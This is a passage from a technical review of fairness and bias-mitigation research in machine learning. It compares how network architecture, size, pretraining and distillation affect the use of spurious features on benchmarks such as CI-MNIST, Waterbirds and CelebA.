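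An accuracy of 73% would be close to the best possible result in the versions with flipped labels and a poor one in the rest. Guessing gives an accuracy of 10%, 33% or 50%, depending on the number of classes. A classifier that uses only colour does as well as guessing if the test colours are random, but much worse if they are reversed or swapped. In the latter case, a method could beat ERM by a wide margin without having learned to recognise digits.

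Versions with the same classes and the same correlation can still differ in where the correlation comes from. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes three variants of the two-class task. In one, a hidden factor affects both colour and label. In another, colours are first assigned at random, and the correlation comes from selecting which images to keep. Only in the variant built by selection does the probability of each label for a given image stay the same across environments.

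The name "Biased MNIST" also now refers to more than one dataset. *OccamNets* enlarged the grid to 5 × 5 cells, dropped the digit's position from the list of biases and raised the bias probability to 0.95. All the remaining properties match the digit in about 74% of training images, up from 8% in the original, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

De Moura Matos and colleagues use the name "BiasedMNIST" for a different dataset, in which the background colour is the only bias. They call the dataset with many biases BiasedMNISTv2 and leave it for future work. In their version, small changes in the strength of the bias have a large effect on accuracy. When 99% of the training backgrounds match the digit, ERM reaches 88.9% on an unbiased test and LfF reaches 95.1%. When 99.7% match, ERM reaches 66.1% and LfF only 63.7%, so LfF loses its lead. Datasets with the same matching rate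 can also differ in difficulty. Nam and colleagues also trained on ten digits with colours that matched 99% of the time, but their ERM network reached only 50.3%.

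## Can changing the network do as much as a mitigation method?

On CI-MNIST, a dataset of digits on red and blue backgrounds, replacing a multilayer perceptron with a convolutional network (CNN) helped a rare group as much as the best mitigation method did. When background colour also predicted the label, the method helped more than the change of network. Nobody ran that method on the CNN, so the benchmark results don't show whether using one makes the other unnecessary.

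### CI-MNIST by network

An MLP has a separate weight between every pixel and every unit of its first layer, while a CNN applies the same small filters at every location in the image. Reddy and colleagues trained one of each by ERM, alongside four versions of LAFTR whose adversaries target different fairness criteria. Each cell below gives the equalized odds score, then the accuracy on the balanced test set. The sensitive attribute is background colour except in the last row, where it is the position of the small grey box.

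| Training set | Plain MLP | Plain CNN | LAFTR, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.97, 95% | 0.98, 96% | 0.98–0.99, 96–97% |
| 2,500 blue images per class | 0.93, 94% | 0.98, 96% | 0.97–0.98, 96% |
| 250 blue images per class | 0.74, 84% | 0.97, 96% | 0.96–0.97, 95–96% |
| 25 blue images per class | 0.59, 77% | 0.92, 93% | 0.91–0.92, 91–94% |
| Colour predicts the label 90% of the time | 0.65, 81% | 0.78, 88% | 0.85, 91–92% |
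| Colour predicts the label 99% of the time | 0.15, 56% | 0.12, 56% | 0.28–0.34, 64–67% |
| Box position predicts the label 90% of the time | 0.76, 87% | 0.82, 90% | 0.86–0.87, 92–93% |

With 25 blue images per class, accuracy on the blue minority was 58% for the MLP, 88% for the CNN and 84% to 89% for the MLP with LAFTR. All of them classified 97% or 98% of the red images correctly. Replacing the MLP with the CNN raised accuracy on blue images by 30 points, and adding LAFTR to the MLP raised it by 26 to 31. Each figure is an average of three runs, so a difference of a point or two between the CNN and LAFTR means little.

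Switching from an MLP to a CNN is a weaker substitute for a mitigation method once the sensitive attribute predicts the label. When it predicts the label 90% of the time, the CNN gained 0.13 over the MLP in equalized odds, and LAFTR gained 0.20. At 99%, the CNN gained nothing. LAFTR gained 0.13 to 0.19, but its score was still too low for any version to be acceptable in use.

With 25 blue images per class, the MLP hardly learned to recognise digits on a blue background at all, a cruder failure than an accuracy of 58% suggests. Its false positive rates differed between the colours by 0.54 on average and its true positive rates by 0.28. Its demographic parity gap was 0.41, exactly half the sum, which on a balanced test set requires the two differences to have the same sign in every run. But the MLP was right for 97% of red images, so its true positive rate on red was near 1 and its false positive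 rate near 0. The two rates on blue could not both be much higher than on red, or both much lower, so in each run one difference must have been large and the other small. Which one was large must have varied between runs. The averages fit two runs in which the MLP labelled most blue images even and one in which it labelled most of them odd.

CFair's equalized odds score of 0.94 in the same setting is unusable, though it is the highest of any method and would break the pattern. It belongs to the impossible pair discussed earlier, in which demographic parity was only 0.66. That is the best parity score over all of CFair's tuning settings, so no setting can have had an equalized odds score above about 0.66. CFair classified 60% of blue images correctly, two percentage points more than the plain MLP, so it belongs near the MLP in the ranking and far below the CNN.

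A similar check casts some doubt on the tie between LAFTR and the CNN. On a balanced test set, a network's equalized odds score can't exceed one minus its accuracy gap. The version of LAFTR that targets equalized odds is 98% accurate on red and 84% on blue, so its score can be at most 0.86, yet the table lists 0.91. The values must come from different settings of the adversary's coefficient, for which Reddy and colleagues tried five values and kept the best result in each column. The plain CNN has no such coefficient, and its row is consistent with a single network to within rounding, so if anything the reporting favoured LAFTR.

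### The missing combination

LAFTR and CFair used the same kind of encoder as the plain MLP, with three fully connected layers of 32, 32 and 16 units. This makes MLP against LAFTR a reasonable test of the method, and MLP against CNN a test of the network. LAFTR against CNN is a test of neither, because both things change at once. With 25 blue images per class, the equalized odds scores are:

| | Fully connected encoder | Convolutional encoder |
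|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| LAFTR | 0.91–0.92 | Not run |

How to interpret the other cells depends on the empty one, LAFTR combined with a CNN. If LAFTR and convolution solve the same problem, the combination would score about 0.92 and anyone with a CNN could do without LAFTR. If they solve different problems, it would score higher. The two possibilities would be easier to distinguish in the setting where colour predicts the label 90% of the time, because the combination would score about 0.85 there if the gains overlap completely and about 0.98 if they add.

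The published code offers no obvious way to combine a mitigation method with a convolutional encoder. In the command documented for *Codebase for Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, the architecture setting accepts the MLP, the CNN or one of the mitigation methods. It has no option for LAFTR with a convolutional encoder, for example.

FFVAE has a convolutional encoder whose first three layers match those of the plain CNN. It still had only 51% accuracy on blue images in the scarcest setting, and when colour predicted the label 90% of the time, its equalized odds score was 0.45, below the plain MLP's 0.65. Convolution alone is therefore not enough. FFVAE's encoder is trained without the digit labels, so the same layers can learn very different features from the CNN's.

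Even the CNN's advantage over the MLP may come partly from its depth or size rather than from convolution. Based on the listed layer sizes, the CNN's encoder has five layers and about 367,000 parameters (weights and biases), and the MLP's has three layers and about 100,000.

On the Adult census records, the comparison between methods is confounded by differences in network size. Reddy and colleagues used the layer sizes from each method's original paper, so LAFTR's encoder has a single layer of 8 units and CFair's a single layer of 60, while the plain MLP has three layers. LAFTR has about 900 parameters in total, CFair 6,800 and the MLP 5,200. With balanced ages, LAFTR's accuracy was at least ten points below CFair's. With age and income correlated, CFair's equalized odds score was 0.96 and LAFTR's 0.82 to 0.83, the reverse of their order on CI-MNIST. This reversal may be due to the networks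 rather than the type of data, because the two methods had equal encoders on CI-MNIST and very unequal ones on Adult.

### Shared weights

Weight sharing plausibly explains why the CNN coped with so few blue images. The CNN's first layer applies 32 filters at 256 locations, and each filter covers a patch of 4 × 4 pixels in three colour channels. Fifty blue images (25 in each class) therefore give each filter 12,800 patches to learn from. In the MLP, each first-layer weight belongs to one pixel in one colour channel, so it receives only 50 values from the same images.

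Filters can also cancel a uniform background with few weights. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour gives zero on plain blue and on plain red, and a large value at the edge of a digit. If the CNN learns such a filter from red images, the filter also works on blue ones with little change. A unit in the MLP cancels the background only if its weights over the whole image sum to zero in each colour channel, and training on 99.9% red images does little to balance them for blue.

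The representations partly fit this account. After training on balanced data, a new classifier could recover the background colour from the CNN's representation only 56% of the time, which is close to chance and far below the 91% for the MLP and at least 99% for LAFTR given earlier. But when colour predicted the label 90% of the time, recovery from the CNN rose to 85%, and at 99% it was perfect. Convolution seems to make it easy for a network to discard colour when it doesn't help predict the label, without preventing the network from using it when it does.

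All of this is still a hypothesis, because the benchmark has no run that separates weight sharing from depth and parameter count. One could test it by applying the same pixel shuffle to every image. A fully connected network would lose nothing, because its architecture ignores which pixels are neighbours, while a CNN would lose whatever it gains from applying one filter everywhere. Another test would keep the CNN's layers but give each location its own weights.

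### Access to position

There is a direct experiment on position bias. A filter responds the same way to a pattern anywhere in the image, and many CNNs then average each filter's responses over the whole image, which discards most of the remaining location information. Such a network should therefore have difficulty using a bias that depends only on position.

One of the seven biases in Biased MNIST is position, as each digit has a preferred cell in the grid. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much more accurate a CNN was when the digit was in its preferred cell than when it was elsewhere. The gaps ranged from 2.2 to 8.7 points, so the network made little use of position even though position predicted the digit as well as the other six properties did. When they switched to CoordConv, a convolutional layer with extra input channels that hold each pixel's coordinates, the gaps rose to between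 11.1 and 25.6 points.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of MLP and CNN, because the change to the network is small and targets one kind of information. It also complicates comparisons of mitigation methods. On the ordinary CNN, every method would appear to resist the position bias well, but mostly because of the network.

A CNN can use position. The CNN of Reddy and colleagues shrinks the image to a 4 × 4 grid and then applies a 4 × 4 filter with separate weights for each cell, so this layer can distinguish left from right. When the position of the grey box predicted the label 90% of the time, the CNN's equalized odds score for the box fell from 0.99 to 0.82. A new classifier could recover the box's position from the CNN's representation 88% of the time, against 67% for the MLP's. Even so, the CNN's predictions depended less on the box, which made it the fairer of the two, at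 0.82 against 0.76.

Withholding position from a network works as a mitigation only if the task doesn't depend on position. Even then, the network may still use colour.

### A preference for simple features

When several features predict the label equally well, networks tend to rely on one and neglect the others. Researchers call this a preference, meaning only that the trained network's output usually follows that feature. If all architectures had the same preferences, changing the architecture would be of limited use in reducing reliance on the preferred features.

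In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this with images of simple shapes that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In training, all four properties varied together, so each predicted the label perfectly. They then varied the properties independently in testing to see which one the network used. With three classes, the predictions of a network that uses only colour match the colour label every time and each of the other labels a third of the time.

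They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, ten times each. All three relied mainly on colour. The predictions of the fully connected network and the transformer agreed with each of the other properties a third of the time, as expected of a network that uses only colour. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces where age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label, every architecture relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three properties fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on data where all three agreed, so the photographs probably contained another, unlabelled cue.

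Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of each cue, which they estimate as the size of the smallest ResNet20 that can fit the cue's labels with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the largest size they tried. The link to training comes from an earlier theoretical result about the probability p(f) that randomly chosen parameters produce a function f:

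p(f) ≲ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants, with a > 0. Each added unit of complexity multiplies the bound by the same fraction, so simple functions take up most of the space that training searches.

To check this, the researchers started ResNet20 at a solution that relied on a chosen cue, perturbed its parameters and trained it again. Networks that started with colour returned to it even after large perturbations, while those that started with another cue drifted towards colour. By this measure, the order of preference was colour, shape, scale, orientation. The complexity estimates also put colour first and orientation last, but they put scale ahead of shape, so abundance in parameter space explains the preferences only roughly.

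Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, offer a different predictor, namely how easily a feature can be read from the network before training. They tested two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. A linear classifier on the frozen upper layers of each untrained network recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. When they trained the networks on labels that two of these features each predicted perfectly, both architectures favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The less favoured feature was sometimes harder to recover after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

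A network can also rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a five-layer MLP strings of 32 binary digits containing an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and a hard one, which requires a nonlinear combination of inputs. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time throughout. When the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the network already relied mainly on the easy one, which lowered its accuracy.

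That result probably explains why replacing the MLP with a CNN had no effect on CI-MNIST when colour predicted the label 99% of the time. Colour is far easier to extract than the digit, and it predicts the wrong label for only 500 of the 50,000 training images. A network that uses colour therefore gains almost nothing from learning digits, whatever its architecture. At 90%, colour is wrong for 5,000 images, which is enough for a difference between architectures to show.

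Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the order depends only on the nature of the cues and not on the architecture. The CoordConv experiment is hard to reconcile with this as a general claim, because the use of one cue rose sharply when the network changed and the images stayed the same. The disagreement may arise because the four cues they compared do not include position, where one would most expect a fully connected and a convolutional network to differ. They also measured complexity only with ResNet20, so their figures describe how hard a cue is for that network. Both results fit a version of the hypothesis in which networks favour whatever is simple for them, and colour is simple for every common architecture while position is simple for only some. Hermann and Lampinen's method could test this, because position should be much easier to recover from the untrained network with coordinates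 than from the one without.

Two networks can also favour the same cue but differ in how strongly they rely on it. ResNet20 favoured the same cue as the fully connected network, but less exclusively. Similarly, on CI-MNIST at 90%, the CNN relied on colour, but less than the MLP did. The two experiments differ in data, depth and training, so their results are only loosely comparable. The vision transformer is harder to compare with the other two networks because Scimeca and colleagues trained it with a different optimiser.

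### Size

A larger network might have enough capacity to learn the digit as well as the colour. It might also have enough to memorise the few exceptions to a spurious correlation, which would bring its training loss to zero without helping it classify new minority examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa et al., 2020) supports the second possibility. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell et al., 2024) summarises that paper as showing that having more parameters than needed can lower overall test error but still hurt performance on minority groups.

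Reddy and colleagues looked for this effect on CI-MNIST by training classifiers of width 32 and 64. They saw no such trend, but say the question needs more work. Their test could hardly have detected one, because they varied only the classifier on top of the encoder and kept the encoder's width at 32. For the MLP, doubling the classifier's width adds about 3,700 parameters to a model of roughly 100,000, or around 4%.

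Comparing the two baselines doesn't isolate the effect of network size either. The CNN's encoder has nearly four times as many parameters as the MLP's, and the CNN does much better on the blue group, so a larger network is not always worse for a minority. But the architectures also differ, and a bigger MLP might have done worse than the small one.

Subramonian and colleagues study the question theoretically. Their model of a network multiplies an input of d features by a fixed random matrix to get m numbers, then learns a weight for each. Changing m changes only the size of the network. They derive formulas for the test error in each of two groups when the number of training examples n, the number of features d and the size m all grow in fixed proportion. A network is small when m/n is below 1 and overparameterised when it is above 1.

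They measure how much of a gap between groups comes from training one model on both:

amplification = (error gap of one model trained on both groups) / (error gap of two models, each trained on one group)

If separate models for two groups have errors of 0.10 and 0.14, and a shared model has errors of 0.08 and 0.20, the gaps are 0.04 and 0.12. The amplification is therefore 3. The shared model does worse on the second group than that group's own model, and most of the shared model's gap does not reflect how hard the second group is to predict.

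In this theory, bias amplification can occur even when groups are equal in size and there is no spurious correlation. Having more features than training examples can make it worse in an overparameterised network. Some gaps between groups do not shrink no matter how many parameters are added, and there may be an optimal regularisation strength or training time. Adding parameters is therefore not a general remedy, and whether a network is too large depends on the data and the regularisation penalty.

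The predictions matched experiments on synthetic data and on a version of Colored MNIST. However, the model network has no nonlinear step, and Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that such models often can't learn even a single unit of the kind used in ordinary networks. The theory also concerns squared error in regression, so it can't predict how many points of worst-group accuracy a wider CNN would gain or lose.

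### Networks designed to resist bias

Unlike the MLP and the CNN, OccamNets, by Shrestha and colleagues, were designed to resist bias through their architecture. An OccamNet tends to use only as many layers as it needs for each image and to base its prediction on few locations in the image. Training can override both tendencies, so the network can still learn a more complex solution if a simple one fails.

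In experiments, OccamNets matched or outperformed the leading mitigation methods on standard architectures. Adding those methods to OccamNets improved the results further, so the gains from the network and the methods overlapped only in part. The CI-MNIST benchmark doesn't combine a changed network with a mitigation method. The OccamNets results come from other methods and another architecture, so they don't show how LAFTR would perform on a CNN, but they are a good reason to test it.

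OccamNets also seem to conflict with the explanation of Scimeca and colleagues. If networks pick up spurious features because they favour simple solutions, pushing them further towards simplicity should make the problem worse. The two groups probably mean different things by "simple". Scimeca and colleagues call a cue simple if a small network can compute it, and colour is the standard example. OccamNets restrict depth and the area of the image they use, which works against a cue spread over many locations even if it is easy to compute. Nobody has tested this reading on CI-MNIST, but it implies that an OccamNet would help little against the coloured backgrounds there, because one small patch in the corner is enough to tell red from blue.

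## Does a method that helps one network help another?

A method that reduces bias in one network often helps another, but the size of the gain varies widely, and a method that ranks first on one network can rank last on another. "Transfer" can mean three things. Researchers can retrain the same method on a new network, which is what "architecture-independent" usually means in papers. They can debias one model and use its outputs to train a second, which is called distillation. Or they can take a test that exposed bias in one model and run it on other models, which shows whether the models share weaknesses but doesn't transfer any mitigation.

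Testing whether a ranking of methods holds across networks requires running several methods on several networks with the same data. Many papers vary the network and the data together. De Moura Matos and colleagues, for example, tested BISE, which prunes a trained network down to a less biased part, on a convolutional network, a ResNet-18, a multilayer perceptron and the language model BERT. Each network had one or more datasets of its own, so a difference in BISE's gain could come from the network or the data.

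### FairIF on three small networks

In *FairIF*, Wang, Wu and He (2022) tested ERM and six mitigation methods on the same three versions of CI-MNIST with three networks: an MLP, a CNN and LeNet, an early convolutional network for handwritten digits.

Their own method, FairIF, reweights the training examples without knowing their groups. It first trains a network by ERM until the loss settles. It then estimates how the network's parameters would have changed if training example i had counted slightly more:

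change in parameters ≈ −H⁻¹ × g(i) × ε(i)

Here ε(i) is the extra weight on the example, g(i) is the gradient of its loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the solution. This estimate is called the influence function. It also gives a predicted change in any smooth score on a validation set, so FairIF can choose all the extra weights together to minimise

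(TPR gap + predicted change)² + (TNR gap + predicted change)² + λ × size of ε

TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates, and the gaps are between groups in the validation set, which is the only data that needs group labels. If one group's true positive rate is 0.10 higher, the first term is zero when the predicted effects of the extra weights add up to −0.10. The last term keeps the extra weights small, because the estimate holds only for small changes. FairIF then retrains the network with weight 1/n + ε(i) on each example.

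The weights depend on the network's own gradients, so FairIF computes new ones for every network. What transfers is the procedure.

In the first version of the data, 15% of the images in each class are red. In the second, 85% of one class and 15% of the other have a blue background, so colour predicts the label. The table gives the accuracy gap between colours, in percentage points, for the first version and the odds gap (one minus the equalized odds score) for the second. Lower values are better for both measures.

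| Method | Red rare: MLP | Red rare: CNN | Red rare: LeNet | Colour predicts label: MLP | Colour predicts label: CNN | Colour predicts label: LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.46 | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| CFair | 1.75 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| DOMIND | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| ARL | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.034 |
| FairSMOTE | 1.03 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
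| Influence | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| FairIF | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.053 | 0.004 | 0.018 |

DOMIND, FairSMOTE and CFair use the training set's group labels. ARL trains a second, adversarial network to set the example weights. Influence, an earlier method, also reweights examples using influence functions.

### Does the order of the methods stay the same?

Wang and colleagues conclude that FairIF is mostly among the top two methods regardless of the network. That is roughly true, but the order of the other methods changes a great deal from one network to another. When red is rare, CFair has the largest accuracy gap of the seven methods on the MLP and the smallest on both the CNN and LeNet. FairIF ranks second on the MLP and the CNN, and sixth on LeNet. When colour predicts the label, Influence has the smallest odds gap on the MLP, ties for the largest on the CNN and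 has the largest on LeNet.

Rank correlation measures how similar the order of the methods is on two networks, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the odds gap, it is about 0.15 between the MLP and the CNN, 0.11 between the MLP and LeNet, and 0.98 between the CNN and LeNet. The order was therefore nearly the same on the two convolutional networks, but the order on the MLP had little relation to either. When red is rare, the correlations are lower, at 0.11, −0.43 and 0.46 for the same three pairs.

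Whether a method did better or worse than ERM varied less across networks than its rank among the methods. When colour predicted the label, CFair, FairSMOTE and FairIF had a smaller odds gap than ERM on every network, and ARL had a larger one on every network. Only DOMIND and Influence did better than ERM on some networks and worse on others. DOMIND did slightly worse than ERM on the MLP but removed most of the gap on the CNN. The size of the effect varied widely even for methods that always helped. FairIF reduced ERM's odds gap by 18% on the MLP, 91% on the CNN and 31% on LeNet.

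Some of the changes in ranking are probably noise. All seven methods lie within 0.26 points of each other when red is rare, and an accuracy gap at LeNet's level of accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points on a test set of 10,000 images, the usual size for CI-MNIST. The changes on the CNN when colour predicts the label are less likely to be noise, because the odds gap is below 0.01 for four methods and above 0.04 for the other three.

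The ranking of methods also depends on the metric. With the CNN and colour correlated with the label, CFair ties for second on the odds gap, at 0.7 points, but comes last on the accuracy gap, at 2.8 points. The accuracy gap can't exceed the odds gap on a balanced test set, so the test set probably has the same correlation as the training set. That would also help explain why the plain MLP reached 98% accuracy, far above the 81% that Reddy and colleagues measured on a balanced test set after training with a slightly stronger correlation.

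Wang and colleagues also applied FairIF to three pretrained networks. On FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced by race, it reduced the odds gap by 49% for ResNet-18, 78% for ResNet-34 and 37% for ResNet-50. On CelebA, the reductions were 37%, 26% and 28%. Accuracy changed by less than half a percent in every case. These runs compare FairIF only with ordinary fine-tuning, so they are evidence that it helps several ResNets, but they don't show whether it would still outperform competing methods on them.

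### Face recognition, where effects change sign

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) argue that one should look for a fairer network before trying to repair an unfair one. They study face identification, in which a network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a match is correct if the photograph with the closest numbers shows the same person. A photograph's rank is the number of photographs of other people that are closer to it than the nearest one of the same person, so a correct match has rank 0. Rank disparity is the difference between the average ranks of men and women.

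The first part of the study compares only networks and their training settings, using 29 architectures in 355 training runs on gender-balanced subsets of CelebA and VGGFace2, a larger set of faces. Among models with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, so choosing the most accurate network is a poor way to find a fair one.

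They then searched automatically for a better network, starting from the Dual Path Network, a convolutional design that had done well on both datasets. The search allowed nine choices for each of three operations in the network's repeating block, giving 729 possible architectures. The search also covered the loss, optimiser and learning rate, so the gains can't be attributed to the architecture alone. The networks it found, such as SMAC_010, are named after their three operations.

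In the second part, Dooley and colleagues applied each of three mitigation methods to four networks on each dataset. One method randomly flips training labels in the better-off group, another uses different margins between identities for different groups, and the third, SensitiveNets, trains an adversarial network to remove sensitive information from the features. The table shows rank disparity.

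| Network | Training data | No mitigation | Flipped labels | Group margins | SensitiveNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC_301 | VGGFace2 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| DPN | VGGFace2 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| ReXNet | VGGFace2 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Swin | VGGFace2 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| SMAC_000 | CelebA | 2.18 | 0.03 | 2.28 | 2.18 |
| SMAC_010 | CelebA | 2.27 | 5.46 | 2.50 | 2.12 |
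| SMAC_680 | CelebA | 1.96 | 4.50 | 4.16 | 2.09 |
| ArcFace | CelebA | 4.60 | 2.70 | 5.60 | 3.00 |

Of the 24 combinations, 9 lowered the disparity, 14 raised it and 1 left it unchanged. Each method was the best choice for at least one network, and for two networks the best choice was no mitigation.

Flipping labels nearly eliminated the disparity on SMAC_000 but more than doubled it on SMAC_010, although the two networks' blocks differ in only one operation. A possible reason is that flipping damaged recognition in general on SMAC_010, where the error rose from 4.1% to 12.3%, compared with a rise from 3.3% to 5.2% on SMAC_000. Dooley and colleagues also saw large variation between seeds for some networks, so the 0.03 result would need several repeats before anyone relied on it.

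Their case for searching first has stronger evidence. Without any mitigation, SMAC_301 has lower error and lower disparity than each of the other three VGGFace2 networks with any of the methods. The searched networks also had smaller gaps than existing ones on two other datasets, where the sensitive attributes were race and age, although the search had used only gender.

### Transformers and pretraining

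Most networks in use today start from pretrained weights, which carry features learned from other images. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) studied how much pretraining matters under ERM alone, so they compared networks but not mitigation methods. Unlike a CNN, a vision transformer (ViT) splits an image into patches and lets every patch use information from every other.

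They fine-tuned both kinds on Waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird. The pretraining data were either ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images, or ImageNet-21k, with 12.8 million. These are the worst-group accuracies for two networks of nearly equal size:

| Network | Parameters | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
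| ResNet-50 (BiT version) | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |

The transformer is 17 points worse after the smaller pretraining and 10 points better after the larger one, so two papers that each used only one of these pretrainings would reach opposite conclusions. The comparison is imperfect because the two transformers were also pretrained with different image augmentations.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) doubt that transformers have any special advantage over convolutional networks. Trained with ERM, their ConvNeXt Large, a recent convolutional network pretrained on a similarly large version of ImageNet, reached 88.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.3% for the best transformer of Ghosal and colleagues. They tested up to 78 models per dataset and saw no qualitative difference between the two families.

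*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) also does not separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining. It compares only networks, on the task of telling a live face from a photograph or mask. A pretrained transformer had a gap of 0.13 points between African and East Asian subjects, compared with 0.75 in earlier work with classical methods. But a smaller transformer trained from scratch had an error rate 3.3 times as high for one ethnic group as for another.

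Izmailov and colleagues also offer an explanation of when a method should transfer. Using a single network per dataset, they compared ERM, reweighting and Group DRO before and after deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits the last layer on balanced data. On Waterbirds, DFR raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while Group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. After DFR, no method's features beat ERM's by more than one or two points on any dataset. Group DRO's gain therefore came mostly from weighting the features better, and very little of it came from learning better features.

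If that holds generally, such a method can help any network whose encoder already represents the real feature well, and the resulting score depends on the encoder. In a second experiment, comparing networks rather than methods, Izmailov and colleagues trained each network by ERM and then applied DFR. On three of four datasets, worst-group accuracy after DFR increased linearly with ordinary accuracy before DFR. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, where DFR often failed to improve the network.

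The network with the highest worst-group accuracy under ERM may not be the best choice once a mitigation method is added. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy under ERM, at 51%, but after DFR, networks with higher average accuracy had the highest worst-group accuracy, with ConvNeXt Large reaching 92.2%.

Pretraining alone can give a network most of the features it needs. A ConvNeXt Large that had never been trained on Waterbirds scored 94% once DFR had fitted a last layer, and 94.3% when it was trained on the dataset first. The larger ImageNet includes many of the same bird species. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining.

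The effect of model size also depends on the training setup. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that larger networks generally improve worst-group accuracy under ERM when combined with suitable pretraining and class balancing, but can reduce it otherwise.

### Recent tests on several backbones

Papers on new methods now often repeat an experiment on a second or third backbone (the pretrained network that supplies the features). *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) compares its method with ERM on Waterbirds:

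| Backbone | Pretraining | ERM, worst group | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 72.6% | 92.2% | 19.6 |
| ViT-base | ImageNet-1k | 49.4% | 86.4% | 37.0 |
| ViT-base | ImageNet-21k | 69.9% | 86.8% | 16.9 |

The method helps in every case, and it helps most where ERM is weakest. But Ghosal and colleagues got 89.3% from ERM alone with a base-size transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is higher than the method reaches here. The two setups may differ in image size or training schedule, but their ERM results differ by 19 points, more than the method gains in the last row.

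*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) compares several methods on two backbones. Its own method, which trains the classifier on images with exchanged backgrounds, kept its average accuracy and lost a little worst-group accuracy when the classifier changed from a ResNet-50 to a vision transformer. All the baselines became much worse. However, the experimenters didn't retune any method for the transformer, and changed the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay by one general recipe. The baselines may have failed because their settings didn't transfer, and a search for new settings might restore their accuracy. The result is still useful to someone who can't retune a method for a new network.

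Details of a method can matter more on one network than on another. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that DFR's success on Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, depends on whether one balances the groups by discarding examples from large groups, repeating examples from small ones, or weighting the loss. Someone who tried only one of these might wrongly conclude that DFR doesn't work on transformers.

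*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports a smaller change. Whitening rescales a network's features and removes the correlations between them before a method refits the last layer, while standardization only rescales them. Results on a newer vision transformer and a newer language model mostly matched the earlier ones on ResNet-50 and BERT, except that whitening lost its advantage over standardization on CelebA.

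*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests one method on three sizes each of CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn from images paired with text. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was between 90.6% and 95.6% for all six models. The paper attributes this to the method and calls the effect independent of scale. However, the comparison has no ERM baseline or rival method, so it doesn't show how much the method contributed to these scores.

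### Passing a debiased model on

A company might debias a large model, then deploy a smaller one that imitates it. In distillation, the small model (the student) is trained to reproduce the output scores of the large one (the teacher). *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tested whether the student also inherits the teacher's resistance to spurious correlations.

They used five sizes from each of four families: BERT and T5 for text, ResNet and ViT for images. The smallest BERT has 2 layers and the largest 24. For each mitigation method, they trained a teacher, a student that learned from it, and a network of the student's size that used the method without a teacher. They ran ERM and eight mitigation methods, some for text and some for images, with three seeds each. The image datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA. The text tasks were to judge whether one sentence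 follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing.

Each model was tested on ordinary data and on hard data where the spurious correlation fails. For images, the hard data are the worst group. The table shows average differences in points for standard distillation and three attempts to improve it.

| Version of distillation | Teacher and student, ordinary data | Teacher and student, hard data | Student and directly trained network, ordinary data | Student and directly trained network, hard data |
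|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Better training data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Step by step through the sizes | 3.6 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Student starts from teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

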